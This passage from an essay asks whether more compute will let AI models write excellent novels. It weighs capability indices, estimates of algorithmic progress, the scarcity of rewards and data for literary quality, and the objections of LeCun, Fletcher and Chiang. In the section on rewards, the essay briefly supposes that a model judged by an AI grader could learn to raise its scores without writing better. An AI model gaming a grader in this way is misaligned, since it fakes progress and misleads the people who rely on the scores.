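Here $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the test's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a computer can work out all the abilities and difficulties together and compare two models that never took the same test.

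Epoch's published index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). The original GPT-4 scores 125.8 (Epoch, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*), and GPT-6 Astra scores 167 (Epoch's page on the model, September 2026). The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since the spring of 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Ho and colleagues found a similar speed-up in an earlier set of data. But when they tested their detector on simulated data with no speed-up, it still reported one 38 per cent of the time on average.

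The rise comes from two trends. The training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, according to an estimate cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Algorithms have also become more efficient, so training a model of a given ability takes less compute each year.

Estimates of this second trend range from about 2 to 60 times a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published an influential estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, quotes a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a figure from a separate Gundlach paper, *Price of Progress*. Aaron Scher's online essay *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate.

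| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | Training efficiency, 2012 to 2023, against an older type of model |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8 times | Training efficiency, 2012 to 2023 |
| *Price of Progress* | 3 times | Efficiency of running a finished model |
| Amodei | About 4 times | Training efficiency |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | Training efficiency of leading models |
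| Scher | Up to 60 times | Compute needed to match an ability that earlier models already had |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that making a model cheaper to train is different from making it cheaper to run, so the figures of 3 and 4 don't show agreement, even though they are close. Engineers can make a model cheap to run by training it to imitate a larger one, but this does not help anyone build the larger one. *GATE* notes that catching up with existing models may also be much easier than going beyond them. A method that produces a novel of today's quality at a sixtieth of the cost will therefore not necessarily produce a better one.

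The figure of 6 also depends on a fragile step. Ho and colleagues had to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, so they looked at families of models that one company had trained in the same way at different sizes. Within a family, ability rose in line with the logarithm of training compute, at a rate they call *k*. They put *k* at 0.168 and found that among leading models, the part of ability that compute did not explain rose by 0.297 a year. The annual gain in efficiency is then

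$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

But *k* comes from only twelve models, four from each of three Meta families. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold annual gain, and Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold gain.

Forecasters often multiply growth in compute by gains in algorithmic efficiency to get growth in *effective compute*. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 47,000-fold in five years if algorithmic efficiency improved 2.1-fold a year, and about 9 million-fold if it improved 6-fold a year.

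### How much of the algorithmic gain depends on scale

Multiplying the hardware and algorithm trends assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute on a small machine as on a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models, removing one innovation at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Together, the ones they tested made a small model only about eight times as efficient, and the total stayed below 100 times even with generous allowances for those they could not test. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

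The researchers then compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading type of language model before 2017, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a fairly low standard of prediction to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, they estimated that switching to an early form of transformer gave a 352-fold gain. Better advice on how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text gave a further 3.7-fold gain. Together, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct, counted in logarithms so that successive multiplications add up.

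This extrapolates far beyond the experiment, whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the result a lot. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because the gap widened within the range the experiment covered.

Hardware alone would need nearly six years to make up the missing factor of 3,360, assuming that compute grew 4.1 times a year and LSTMs kept improving as predicted. Algorithms alone would have done much worse, since the whole decade of algorithmic progress may have been worth only a factor of about 20 at 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount of training compute.

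An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the dependence with an extreme case. In the usual model, capability is the quality of the algorithms *A* multiplied by training compute *T*. In the alternative, better algorithms help only while compute exceeds them, which one can write as

$$C = T \times \min(A, T)$$

If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* above 100 adds nothing without more hardware. The same appendix offers an explanation that is more hopeful for McCarthy's side: researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because their machines kept growing. If the machines had stopped growing, researchers might have found more algorithms that suit small ones.

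Scale also affects which ideas researchers notice. A researcher in 2017 with only a small machine would have measured a modest gain from transformers and might have dropped them. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on computing power to slow the discovery of algorithms too. Moravec made the same argument earlier, and there are now measurements to support it.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what these studies call algorithmic progress might come from better training data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares model designs and data sets from 2019 to 2025 and gives that idea some support, though it calls the simplest reading of its result naive. In 2019 an open data set might have held 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 data sets covered the whole internet, and classifiers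 picked out the pages most likely to improve a model. The idea that data matters this much is plausible for fiction, because fine-tuning on an author's books made trained writers prefer GPT-4o's passages.

### The missing trend for writing

The steep curves come mostly from mathematics, programming and other tasks whose answers a program can check. Of the 38 tests that Ho and colleagues used, one scores creative writing, using short stories graded by AI models. Another uses fiction, but tests whether a model can follow a story. Ho and colleagues, who include Albanie, acknowledge a probable bias towards mathematics and reasoning. A model could therefore gain many points on the index without writing better novels.

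The index predicts most test scores fairly well from a single number, so abilities tend to rise together. Even some checkable tasks are exceptions, though. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming test and worse on a test of recognising places in pictures. Nobody knows whether novel writing would follow the general trend.

Limited evidence suggests that writing improves less with model size than mathematics does. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' results for models without a reasoning stage, DeepSeek V3.1, which has about 22 times as many parameters as Qwen3-30B-A3B, beat it by 19 points in mathematics but by less than one point on WritingBench. Different companies trained the two models in different ways, so size is not the only difference between them. The AI judge may also have been unable to tell good writing from very good writing, which would help explain the small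 gap in writing scores.

Measuring how fast AI is improving at writing novels would require giving each year's leading model the same instructions and budget, and having human readers judge the results blind. Until someone collects that data, forecasts of when AI will write excellent novels have to rely on rates of improvement in other subjects.

### No reliable reward for literary quality

Companies now improve models largely by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments for jobs such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. No program can grade a novel in this way. If an AI judge supplies the reward instead, a model given more computation may learn to get higher scores from that judge without writing better novels.

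But a reward need not be a program. Suppose that two ordinary readers' verdicts on novels correlate at 0.2, about the level of agreement among the general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment. By a standard formula, the average verdict of 25 readers then has a reliability of

$$\frac{25 \times 0.2}{1 + 24 \times 0.2} \approx 0.86$$

Paying 25 ordinary readers $100 each to rate a novel costs $2,500, or $1 million for 400 novels, which is far less than the cost of training a leading model. Their average rating measures popularity, so a company that wanted literary quality would have to pay more for experts. And 400 novels may be far too few to train a model to judge novels well. The objection is strong against scaling up with today's rewards, but it doesn't rule out scaling up with better ones.

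### Too little good text

Good long fiction is scarce by the standards of AI training, and more hardware does not create more of it. A million novels of 100,000 words each would come to 133 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of a 15-trillion-token training set, and most of those novels would not be good enough to imitate.

People learn to write from far less text than models do. Someone who read 50 novels a year for 30 years would have read about 200 million tokens of fiction. A shortage of text is therefore a problem for present algorithms, not for learning in general, so it too is an objection only to relying on more hardware. But Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, sees little clear evidence that models have become better at learning from small amounts of data in recent years, and thinks that companies have mostly widened and improved the data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks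 won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that shortages of data will slow AI progress without stopping it. That article is about automating real-world work in general, where companies can record more examples of people doing their jobs more easily than they can get more great novels.

### No lasting memory or lived experience

A novelist gets better at writing with each book, but a language model can usually carry only notes from one book to the next, and notes are a poor substitute for improved skill. This is a reason to doubt that scaling the present design will close the gap. A company could retrain a model on its own drafts and readers' reactions to them, though whether that would work depends on the quality of the reactions.

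Experience is harder to supply. A model has never dreaded a phone call or been bored at a wedding. But novelists often write well about things they never lived through. Stephen Crane was born six years after the American Civil War ended and had never been in a battle when he wrote *The Red Badge of Courage* (1895), which many readers took for a veteran's work. Crane could, however, draw on having been afraid in other situations. The strong form of the objection is that no amount of training on text could be enough. Even if that is true, a machine that lived among people might be able to learn what it needed.

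### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that language models are the wrong path to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that their errors accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the text somewhere it cannot recover from, the chance that a text of *n* tokens stays on course is

$$(1-e)^n$$

If *e* is one in 10,000, a 133,000-token novel would stay on course about once in 600,000 attempts. The formula assumes that the model can never notice and repair a mistake. Wan and Chen's experiment suggests that it can, at least for contradictions. With organised notes, the contradiction rate was only slightly higher in stories ten times as long, far from the exponential collapse the formula predicts.

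LeCun also compares how much data models and children take in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at 2 million bytes a second the eyes have sent the brain about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. He concludes that text is too poor a source for learning how the world works. But a child may not use all of that visual data. At Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second, 16,000 hours would come to only 72 million bytes.

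LeCun proposes a different kind of model, which learns from video to predict what will happen next in an abstract form and then plans its actions. Training it would also take a great deal of computation, so although he denies that scaling language models will work, he does not oppose scaling in general. Writing a novel also suits language models better than controlling a robot in a kitchen does, because the finished product is text.

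### Fletcher and Chiang on machine authors

The literary scholar Angus Fletcher goes much further in *Why Computers Will Never Read (or Write) Literature* (2021), arguing that a computer's arithmetic unit can only perform logical operations such as AND, OR and NOT, which have no past or future. Because stories depend on causes and effects, he thinks no computer can produce one, whatever its power or program. If he is right, all three claims about scaling fail.

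Fletcher overlooks that a computer has a memory and a clock as well as logic gates, so its state at one moment determines its state at the next. This is how a program can simulate a ball breaking a window, although no single logic gate contains a ball or a window, just as no single neuron contains a plot. Fletcher's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the evidence. Trained writers reading blind have preferred some AI-written narrative passages to human ones, although the passages were short and the researchers had supplied the events.

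The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang makes a subtler objection in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (New Yorker, 2024). He describes art as the result of making a great many choices. By his rough count, a writer makes about one choice per word, so a 10,000-word story takes about 10,000 choices, while a 100-word request for that story takes about 100. The program has to fill in the rest, and Chiang thinks it does so by averaging other writers' choices, which makes the story dull, or by imitating someone's style, which makes it derivative.

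This fits the repetitive plots if it is read as a claim about quality, but it describes how models behave now. A system that wrote twenty openings, compared them and rejected nineteen for good reasons would come much closer to choosing. More computation could make those comparisons possible, as long as the system also had good judgement.

Chiang also thinks that language communicates something only when someone means it, and that a language model doesn't mean anything it writes. Better prose could not overcome this objection, and a reader who accepts it could still find the book excellent. His argument does allow for art made with AI. He mentions the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's DALL-E and exhibited 20 of them. A novelist who worked through thousands of alternatives could be making art by Chiang's standard, and a faster model would let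 them see more alternatives in a day.
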